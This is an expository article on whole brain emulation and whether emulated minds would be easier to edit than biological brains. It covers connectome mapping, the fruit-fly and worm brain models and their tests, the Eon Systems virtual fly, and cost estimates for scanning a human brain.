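# Whole brain emulation and whether emulated minds would be easier to edit than biological brains

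## What whole brain emulation is, and the claim about editing

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way to copy a particular brain into software that then runs as the brain did. In the usual version, a laboratory preserves a brain, scans it finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, builds a computer model from the scan, and runs the model with a real or virtual body attached. Many writers call the procedure mind uploading, and the running copy is called an emulation or an upload. The subject is still largely theoretical, and nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain. It attracts attention because people could copy, pause and back up a mind in software, and perhaps run it faster, none of which they can do with a living mind. A recurring claim in the literature is that an emulation would also be far easier to edit than a biological brain.

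### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when the combined input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre called the axon. Neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, which is slow compared with electronics. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Neuroscientists generally think these changes are a large part of how brains store memories and skills. The rules that govern the changes are called plasticity rules.

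A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. A common estimate for its synapses is 100 trillion, and some estimates are ten times higher, so the average neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. To turn this wiring diagram into something that runs, modellers also need a functional model: equations and parameters for how each neuron responds to its input, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change over time. The map supplies only some of this. Electron microscopes, the usual tools for mapping connectomes, show the shapes of cells and synapses very well, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, that the images carry little information about which neurotransmitters and receptors are present. Nobody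 yet knows how much an emulation must also include of what is in the brain besides neurons and synapses, such as hormones, supporting cells known as glia, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that shift the behaviour of many neurons at once.

That uncertainty matters for editing because an editor can change only what the model represents. An emulation that leaves out dopamine has no dopamine level to raise or lower.

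### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, though people often use the words as synonyms. A model is a simulation if it matches the original's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. It is an emulation if it matches those outputs by running the same internal chain of causes and effects, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

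In their example, an engineer trains a large language model on a person's entire diary. The model may reproduce the person's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory the person never wrote down, it will most likely make up something plausible, because it learned the patterns of the text and never had access to the brain that produced it. An emulation of the person would either retrieve the stored memory or report that it had none.

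A diary contains far less information than a brain. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes. One byte for each of 100 trillion synapses takes up 100 terabytes, roughly 17 million times as much, and one byte per synapse is probably too little. A great many different brains could therefore have written the same diary. The chatbots that some companies now build from a customer's journals are simulations in this sense, however they are advertised.

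The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" is imprecise, so Zanichelli and colleagues grade models along seven dimensions: wiring accuracy, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, realism of individual neurons, neuromodulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also propose a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation", that a model must reach to count as an emulation. A model that reaches this baseline is not necessarily a good copy, and researchers would have to measure its faithfulness separately by comparing its predictions with the living brain.

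The distinction matters for editing because a synapse in an emulation has a counterpart in the original brain, so what neuroscientists learn about one should more or less apply to the other. Changing a number deep inside the diary model reveals nothing about the author, because that number corresponds to nothing in the author's head. The drawback of an emulation is that it also inherits the brain's tangled organisation, which no engineer designed to be easy to maintain.

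### From Moravec to the 2025 report

Proposals to move a mind onto a machine go back at least to 1971, when the biogerontologist George M. Martin suggested it as a route to immortality. The best-known early version came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, first in 1979 and then in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with software a little at a time. For two decades the idea remained mostly a thought experiment and an interest of futurists. In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on what emulation would require in practice, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) developed the discussion into a technical roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*. They judged the project formidable but achievable by extending existing technology. One section of the roadmap, which Shores (2009) covers in a series of reading notes titled *Nick Bostrom & Anders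 Sandberg*, is headed "Little Need for Whole System Understanding". They suggest there that a team could copy a brain if it knew how the small parts behave and connect, without any theory of how those parts produce a memory or a preference. If so, the first emulation might run long before anyone could explain how it works.

The 2025 report reviews seventeen years of progress. In that time, researchers have gone from the wiring of a roundworm to several complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly, and they can now record about a hundred times as much data from living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say comprehensive emulation of mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and they guess that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. One reason they give for pursuing it is that clinicians want a platform for quickly testing neurological and psychiatric treatments.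 This is the most modest form of the editing claim, that a change can be tried on a model before it is tried on a patient.

### The claim and the reply

In what follows, an edit is a deliberate change to a mind's stored state or rules that bypasses the senses and the mind's own learning. Teaching and persuasion also change synapses, but they work through the senses and learning.

The best-known statement of the claim is in chapter 3 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages of digital minds over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. Editability is the first software advantage. Bostrom writes that it is easier to "experiment with parameter variations" in software than in the brain's "wetware". An experimenter could easily try adding neurons to an area of an emulation's cortex, or making the neurons there fire more or less readily, but Bostrom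 says such trials would be far harder in a living brain. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

This claim is narrower than the version people tend to repeat. Bostrom uses the verb "experiment", and both of his examples are coarse adjustments whose effects the experimenter would discover by making them. He does not say that anyone would know beforehand how extra neurons would change a person's character. A few lines later he says that digital minds in general might acquire skills by swapping data files, but that first-generation emulations could not easily do so, because swapping requires a standard format for memories. Elsewhere in the book he doubts that anyone could download large chunks of data from one living brain into another, because every brain has its own format and the meaning probably lies in patterns across very many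 neurons. An emulation would start with the same format as the brain it was copied from.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) returns to the subject on the much more generous assumption that superintelligent AI has arrived safely and human nature "becomes fully malleable". According to the newsletter *New Book Summary*, Bostrom calls the power to modify ourselves and our own internal states "autopotency". Hammerton (2024) notes in a review that a five-page handout in the book analyses AI-directed brain editing, which would add knowledge and skills without study. There Bostrom treats editing biological brains as physically possible with very advanced tools, and editing an uploaded mind as much easier if one knows exactly which edits to make, though that is a large condition.

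The best-known opponent is the economist Robin Hanson, who coined the word "em" for an emulation. He argues that an em would stay about as opaque as the brain it came from, and that people could copy and run ems long before they could usefully redesign them.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious, as Chalmers explains in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Most of the editing question does not depend on the answer, because changing a synapse would alter what the emulation remembers and does whether or not it is conscious.

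### What "easier" could mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean at least five different things. Someone might, for instance, want to get rid of a fear of dogs.

Physical access is the ability to reach the relevant parts of the brain. In a living person, these lie behind bone, in soft tissue with a blood supply, and instruments can do damage on the way to them. In an emulation, every synapse is stored at an address in memory. Bostrom's contrast between software and "wetware" is mostly about access, and it is hard to disagree with him on that point.

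Precision is the ability to change the intended parts and no others. A drug acts on matching receptors, which may be all over the brain, while a program can alter a single number. But changing only the intended parts can still have unintended effects. Some of the synapses that sustain the fear may also store memories of the street where the dog bit, so an editor could change only the intended synapses and still damage those memories.

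An edit to an emulation can be reversed by restarting from a snapshot, a saved copy of the emulation's complete state. This looks like a clear advantage over biological brains, but going back to the snapshot also erases everything the emulation has learned since. Losing an hour is trivial, but after a year the emulation would lose a year of its life. Removing the edit while keeping that year is much harder, because the later learning builds on the change.

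The first human emulation would presumably be enormously expensive, far more so than any brain operation. Once it exists, each further attempt at an edit needs computing time, whereas each further attempt on a patient needs another operation, with its risk and recovery. Editing emulations would therefore be cheaper overall only if someone made many attempts or many copies.

Target knowledge is knowing which parts to change, and how, to get the mental effect one wants. Having the mind stored as a file helps least with this, because a complete list of synapse strengths does not show which synapses are involved in a fear of dogs. An emulation could easily be more accessible than a brain, and edits to it more precise, more reversible and cheaper per attempt, while its editors know no more than a neurosurgeon does about where that fear is.

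### The five steps of an edit

Any edit, to a brain or to an emulation, goes through the same steps, although in practice people skip some of them.

1. Read. Record the mind's present state, or as much of it as bears on the fear. This means the strengths of synapses, and probably also the activity of neurons while the person looks at a dog.
2. Choose the change. Decide which synapses, cells or rules to alter, in which direction and by how much.
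3. Write. Make the alteration, and only that one.
4. Test. Run the altered mind and check that dogs no longer frighten it. Then check everything else, including whether it has kept a sensible caution around dogs that growl.
5. Undo. If the test goes badly, put things back.

Reading and writing both depend on access, writing also depends on precision, and reversibility is the ability to undo an edit. Target knowledge is needed mainly to choose an edit, but also to test it, because an editor has to know what sort of damage to look for. A change in someone's patience or loyalties might take months of ordinary life to show.

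Bostrom's 2014 examples rely on writing, testing and undoing edits, which an emulation would let people do many times over. Hanson's objection concerns choosing which edits to make. Together they raise the question of how far easy repetition can make up for ignorance. Suppose an editor with no idea where the fear lies alters one synapse at a time and tests each change for one minute. Testing all 100 trillion synapses would take about 190 million years of running time. A million copies working in parallel would cut that to 190 years, but this covers only edits to single synapses, and a fear almost certainly involves a great many at once. Blind search at that level is hopeless. The excitability of one area of cortex, however, is a single setting with perhaps a few dozen values worth trying, and an experimenter with copies to spare could test them all in an afternoon.

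## From a preserved brain to a running model

Editing an emulation means changing numbers and rules in a model, so it matters where the modellers got them. Some come from a scan of the brain being emulated, some from experiments on other animals, and quite a few are guesses.

### Fixing, slicing and tracing

Scanning at the level of single synapses destroys the brain, so researchers must first record any brain activity they want to know about. After death, technicians treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. An electron microscope images every section. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next.

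The tracing software can cut a branch off its neuron or merge two neurons, and a single bad merge can assign thousands of one neuron's synapses to its neighbour. People therefore proofread the tracing, and this has been the expensive part. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

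Newer methods aim to reduce both costs. In expansion microscopy, a laboratory infuses the tissue with a swelling polymer, which can enlarge a brain to twenty times its normal size. A light microscope can then show details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. The tissue also keeps its proteins, so researchers can label particular receptors or transmitters to locate them, which electron microscopy mostly cannot do. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has added protein barcodes, which make each neuron light up in its own colour. If the trace of a neuron breaks off, software can look for the same colour on the other side of the gap. Google Research's tracing tool PATHFINDER proofreads about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre takes nearly 15,000 hours, so a whole brain would need many copies of the tool running in parallel.

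Storage is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Compression software can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128.

### What laboratories have mapped, and at what price

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Its first connectome, pieced together from several animals, appeared in 1986, and about ten are now available. Researchers have also fully proofread connectomes of an adult female fruit fly's brain and an adult male's central nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) added a map of a female fly's brain together with her nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Nature* published that map on 8 June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within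 body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Because both parts come from one animal, a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that drive the legs.

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects now under way aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex, which is a little less than a millionth of the brain. Proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells when Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025.

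The same report puts the cost of reconstructing one neuron, from preparing the sample to proofreading, at about $16,500 for the original worm and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The 165-fold fall in price that people quote also involves a change of animal. Mammalian neurons are larger than a larval fish's and have more complicated branches, so tracing them takes more work and leaves more room for error. At $100 each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the low end of the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate. Asimov Press now suggests $100 million, or about $1.40 a neuron, and about five years for the mouse. A human brain has some 1,200 times as many neurons. The Asimov Press figure is a projection from methods that work on small samples. It may well turn out to be right, but nobody has yet tried those methods together on a whole mammalian brain.

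### What the scan leaves out

Even the wiring is an estimate. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model from the map by Bates and colleagues. They report that a Kenyon cell, one of the neurons a fly uses to learn smells, has about 37 outgoing synaptic links in that map, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly's brain. The difference presumably comes from the software that finds synapses rather than from the flies. Bates and colleagues warn that their software can miss some classes of connection.

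Modellers of the fly brain rely on a second piece of software to predict each neuron's transmitter from how its synapses look. It is usually right, but it misclassifies a neuron called APL as excitatory. In the living fly, APL releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA and keeps the Kenyon cells quiet. Minnick and colleagues' model uses every prediction uncorrected, so its APL excites the cells it should inhibit.

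Some connections do not appear in the maps. The fly's electron microscope images do not show gap junctions, the small pores that let electrical current pass directly from one neuron to another. Neuropeptides drift through the tissue and act at a distance, so there is no physical connection to trace.

Recording the living brain can fill part of the gap, because a modeller can adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recording. But no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues put coverage at about 80% of the brain for larval zebrafish and about half the neurons for the worm, usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. In people, doctors can record only from very small regions, during medical treatment. Having both recordings and a connectome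 from the same individual is exceptionally rare in any species.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this. Researchers would study worms, fish and flies to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules relate to its behaviour, then apply that relationship to mammalian brains that they can scan but not record. This seems the most sensible plan available, but it assumes that what holds for a fly's neuron will hold, after some correction, for a human one.

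### An equation for a neuron

The simplest neuron model that still produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It treats the neuron as a single point with one voltage:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = (V_{rest} - v) + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $v$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and $V_{rest}$ is the voltage it settles at without input, −52 millivolts (mV) in the fly model described below. The leak term, $V_{rest} - v$, pulls the voltage back towards rest at a speed set by the time constant $\tau_m$, 20 milliseconds. Input from other neurons arrives through $g$, which fades with its own time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 milliseconds. If $v$ climbs past a threshold of −45 mV, the neuron spikes, $v$ drops back to −52 mV, and input has no effect on the neuron for 2.2 milliseconds.

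A spike reaches the receiving neurons 1.8 milliseconds after it occurs, and there it changes $g$ by an amount $w$:

$$w = \pm N \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

$N$ is the number of synapses from the sending neuron to the receiving neuron, which comes from the connectome. The sign is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

Ten excitatory synapses therefore add 2.75 mV to $g$. The voltage $v$ responds slowly while $g$ fades quickly, so $v$ rises by only about 0.43 mV, peaking about nine milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. In practice, a neuron fires because many spikes reach it close together.

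### The fly model and its tests in live flies

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied these equations to 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain. They gave every neuron the same constants, taken from earlier experiments and models. They set the sign of each connection from the neuron's predicted transmitter, counting GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and everything else as excitatory. The only number they set themselves was the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they chose so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. No neuron in the model fires until someone stimulates the model.

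The team then compared the model with living flies, using optogenetics. Geneticists breed flies in which light of a particular colour switches chosen neurons on or off, so experimenters can manipulate the same neurons in the fly as in the model. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. In the model, 11 of them made MN9 fire, and 10 of those made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 that had no effect in the model, 4 made real flies extend it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect in real flies, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%, which makes the model's 10 correct positive predictions out of 11 better evidence than its overall score.

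Other tests were harder to pass by luck. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and tests in live flies showed the same effect. The team also used the model to pick six neurons that a fly should need to drink water and five that it should not. When they silenced each neuron in live flies, the predictions held for five of the first six and four of the other five.

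In a separate circuit, two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses had much effect on that neuron, and imaging in live flies confirmed this. The other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its signal in the model, which may explain the difference. When the team silenced those three neurons in the model, the weaker group did affect the grooming neuron. Nobody had tried this in a fly at the time of publication.

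The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, or 84% without the screen of 106 types. Its accuracy clearly depended on the wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 models, but in every run with the real strengths. Raising or lowering the strength per synapse by 30% reduced accuracy by only a few points. Whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory mattered more. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

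The model's failures also make sense. One neuron, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and the team suspect that it triggers feeding by stopping that neuron from suppressing others. The model has no background activity, so the second neuron is already silent and inhibiting it does nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to act through neuropeptides, which the model lacks.

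Changes to Shiu and colleagues' model often had the same effect as the same changes to the animal, which is encouraging for someone interested in editing. The evidence covers short pathways from a taste or a touch to a movement. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates, and they did not test memory.

### A fly with a virtual body

On 8 March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this brain model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result. *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, another account of the demonstration republished by Human Progress, credited the earlier brain model with 95%. Both numbers match Shiu and colleagues' 2024 results, which were 91% for all their predictions and 95% for their screen. If the numbers come from those results, they measure the accuracy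 of a brain model without a body and don't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaved.

In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. Two days later the company published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), from which readers can work out what each part of the system did.

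| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring and synapse counts | The connectome |
| Excitatory and inhibitory signs | Software predictions from the scan images |
| Neuron constants | Earlier experiments and models |
| Vision | A separate network with the fly's wiring, which other researchers had trained; it barely affects behaviour |
| Taste and touch | Known sensory neurons, which the engineers switch on when the body meets food or virtual dust |
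| Link from brain to movement | A few neurons that the engineers chose by hand as controls for turning, speed, grooming and feeding |
| Leg movements | Existing controllers, slightly modified, that imitate the walking of real flies |
| Body | A published physics model with 87 joints |

The connectome model roughly determines when the simulated fly turns, grooms or eats, and other software controls how it walks. Eon Systems compares its controls to a steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons running from brain to nerve cord, but the company used a handful, with strengths it admits were somewhat arbitrary. It also says the model largely lacks plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger.

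Critics focused on the trained parts. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a project that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, began in December and made public about two weeks after Eon's announcement. Her team attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, and because a worm has no legs, that ability must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, says in the article that a random network connected to the body the way Eon's model was might also have made it walk.

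Accounts differ on what Eon did. The Transmitter reports that the company joined the parts with deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Eon itself mentions hand-picked links and controllers trained by imitation. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now heads engineering at Eon, told the magazine that the fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". That description seems fair, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "uploaded".

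### Running the wiring without training

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues left out the training and tested whether scrambling the wiring changed the behaviour. They ran 172,433 neurons from the brain-and-nerve-cord map with the 2024 constants and put the network in a simulated body. They released 20 of these simulated flies, with different inputs and starting conditions, into nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources. Flies with scrambled wiring, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and its signs but had different partners, reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed would have found about 7%.

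This is a better experiment than the Eon demonstration, but its headline is easy to over-read. A hand-written steering rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and multiplies the difference by a single number, called the valence. The network supplies only that number, which is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. When Minnick and colleagues removed the fly's smell-learning centre, the mushroom body, the fly reached none of the three sources in a smaller arena. When they replaced the missing signal with a constant valence, it reached all three in every run. So for this task a constant could stand in for the mushroom body, and the real wiring contributed by keeping the valence suitably large.

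Their tests without a body are more informative. They wrote down in advance what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven passed in full. A pathway generally worked if it provided at least 2% of its target's incoming synapses.

Several of the others failed for identifiable reasons. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, could not fire the muscle neuron it controls. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, because much of the connection in a real fly is a gap junction. The pathway worked when the team added an artificial connection equivalent to about 104 synapses on each side. Two steering neurons failed because they turn a real fly partly by reducing activity on one side of the body, and the model had no background activity to reduce. Stimulating them turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

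The giant fibre was easy to repair because physiologists studying living flies had already found the gap junction, which no one could have inferred from the scan.

### The worm, and why wiring does not settle behaviour

Unlike fly modellers, worm modellers have few neurons to simulate and a good deal of data on each. In December 2024 Lei Ma and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*). It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those involved in sensing and movement. Each has a realistic shape and its own ion channels, whereas the fly models represent neurons as identical points.

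The paper's description of its method, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted as *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, shows that this much detail was not enough. After the team built and connected the neurons, the model's structure was accurate but its network activity was unrealistic, so they had to optimise it. The finished simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive smell, as real worms do.

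*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) describes simulations of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the crustacean gut. The researchers ran more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, so matching a circuit's behaviour does not show that a modeller has found the animal's actual values.

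Knowing a brain's wiring narrows the choice of models, but often not to one. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand for a real brain. They gave a "student" network the same connections but different properties for its neurons and synapses, then trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring was often not enough to determine the network's internal activity, even when the network performed a specific task.

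The equation for a single neuron shows how two models can behave identically until someone edits them. The fly model uses 0.275 mV per synapse and a threshold 7 mV above rest. If both numbers are doubled, to 0.55 mV and 14 mV, the neuron spikes at exactly the same moments whatever the input, so nobody could tell from its spikes which version the brain contains. But if an editor raises the threshold by 1 mV to make the neuron less excitable, the original needs 14% more input to fire and the doubled version only 7% more.

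This is a serious problem for an editor, though perhaps not a hopeless one. According to a 2024 seminar abstract on the same work (World Wide, 2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can indicate which neurons to record. In a human brain, however, even a small subset is a very large number of neurons to record from a living person. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They found that predicting activity from wiring is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in all known brains. But experiments in living worms found that signals do not spread quite as the anatomy predicts, which Shiu and colleagues take as a sign of how much passes between neurons outside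 their synapses.

Training can solve the problem, but it can also hide it. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the architecture of a trained movement controller. That may be a good way to build a controller, but Minnick and colleagues point out that once the parameters have been fitted, we can no longer tell how much the wiring explains by itself.

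### Synapses that never change

In Shiu and colleagues' model, the strength of every synapse is fixed, so the model fly responds to its thousandth taste of sugar just as it did to its first. Most large brain models have this limitation. A human emulation built the same way might recall its childhood and hold a conversation of sorts, but it would presumably form no lasting memory of that conversation.

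Modellers hold synapses fixed because a scan captures a single moment. It may show how large a synapse was at death, but not how fast it grew or what would have made it shrink. Researchers have to observe living synapses changing to find the plasticity rule, which probably differs between types of synapse and depends on chemicals such as dopamine. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that even the longest cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Using a slightly wrong rule could also be worse than keeping the synapses fixed, because the model would drift further from the original the longer it ran instead of staying as faithful as it was on the first day.

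Minnick and colleagues tried adding learning to a small part of their simulated fly. They allowed 8,377 of its 11.75 million connections to change, all of them outputs of the Kenyon cells. A connection weakened if its Kenyon cell had been active when a reinforcement signal arrived. The experimenters imposed this signal, which dopamine neurons deliver in a real fly. Before training, all 20 flies walked to the odour. After training, none did, and they turned away from it, as real flies do after learning to associate a smell with punishment.

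The simulated flies' avoidance of the odour was not a memory of it, because they also avoided it after the team gave the reinforcement with no odour present. About two thirds of the model's Kenyon cells fired constantly, with or without an odour, so the training weakened nearly all the connections from Kenyon cells. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour.

The team traced the fault to one class of excitatory neuron early in the smell pathway. In the animal, these cells work largely through electrical connections, but the model counted each of their chemical synapses at full strength. Turning these cells down to 15% of that strength made the Kenyon cells less active. The flies then learned to avoid the odour when it was paired with reinforcement, while all 20 still walked to it after reinforcement alone. One wrong setting outside the learning circuit had therefore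 prevented the fly from learning about a particular smell.

Researchers can use an emulation with frozen synapses to test what an edit does within seconds or minutes, but not what it does to a mind that goes on learning for a year.

### How far the models are from an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define their minimal brain emulation by its grades on seven dimensions, from wiring to time resolution. The table shows the two ends of each scale and where Shiu and colleagues' fly model, among the most successful so far, falls between them.

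| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial or random | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Whole-brain connectome, synapses found by software |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | 127,400 of about 140,000 in the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Two, excitatory and inhibitory |
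| Plasticity | None | Full, with connections that grow and disappear | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Artificial network units | Several compartments per neuron | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Time resolution | No real notion of time | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The fly model does well on wiring and narrowly passes the 90% threshold for a "whole brain", but it gets the lowest possible grade for both plasticity and neuromodulation. Minnick and colleagues' version improves plasticity for one class of synapse, but still has no neuromodulators apart from the reinforcement the experimenters supply.

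Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models of several species, from worm to human, on ten dimensions. None did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. Asimov Press lists four requirements: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all four. A larger scanner would help mainly with the wiring diagram. The other three depend much more on experiments with living tissue, including slow measurements of how synapses change, which nobody can make on a preserved brain.

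## When a human emulation might exist, and what it would cost to run

The wiring diagram is the part of a human emulation whose cost is easiest to estimate, because scanning time grows with the volume of tissue. The cost of experiments on living neurons is much harder to estimate, and people who agree about the scan can still disagree by decades about how long the rest will take.

### The arithmetic of a human scan

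In a long memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the author djbinder starts from the speed of the microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes image up to about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. If each voxel is a cube 10 nanometres wide, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them, so one microscope would need

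$$\frac{5\times10^{17}\ \text{voxels}}{2\times10^{8}\ \text{voxels per second}} = 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years}$$

Imaging a mouse brain would take twenty microscopes four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, or about 48,000 microscopes running for four years. djbinder prices the microscopes at $0.5 million to $10 million each, with about as much again for maintenance. His total of around $100 billion assumes prices near the bottom of that range.

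djbinder describes the mouse scan in the past tense, but no laboratory has mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The 80 microscope-years is a projection, close to the Wellcome Trust's 20 microscopes for about five years, and the human figure is a multiple of it. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust expected the complete mouse map to take up to 17 years. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

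The cheaper route is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging it. The best current version, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, more than electron microscopy would need. A light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM collects voxels 56 times as quickly, which would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 or less each, 16,000 microscopes would cost up to $4 billion and could finish in a year.

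ExA-SPIM's resolution is not yet high enough to trace neurons, so the $4 billion estimate assumes a microscope that combines its speed with LICONN's resolution. The estimate covers only the microscopes. Technicians would also have to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours on each, a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. Storing the images would cost another $2.4 billion a year at cloud prices, even after hundredfold compression, though buying the disks might cut this to a few hundred million.

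djbinder says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, where many of these details appear, and they do contain slips. One appendix has a cubic-millimetre block swelling to 16 centimetres a side, when a sixteenfold expansion gives 16 millimetres. The mistake inflates the volume of gel a thousandfold but does not affect the number of microscopes.

X-rays might be faster still. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that one purpose-built beamline at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, could image a human brain in about a year. He assumed 300-nanometre voxels in tissue expanded fourfold, which is about 75 nanometres in the original brain. djbinder thinks imaging synapses requires about 15 nanometres. Collins accepts that tracing neurons might take finer voxels and more time.

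All these totals also depend on software taking over the proofreading. In the largest human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working full time for a year. Asimov Press credits Google's PATHFINDER with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave almost two million person-years.

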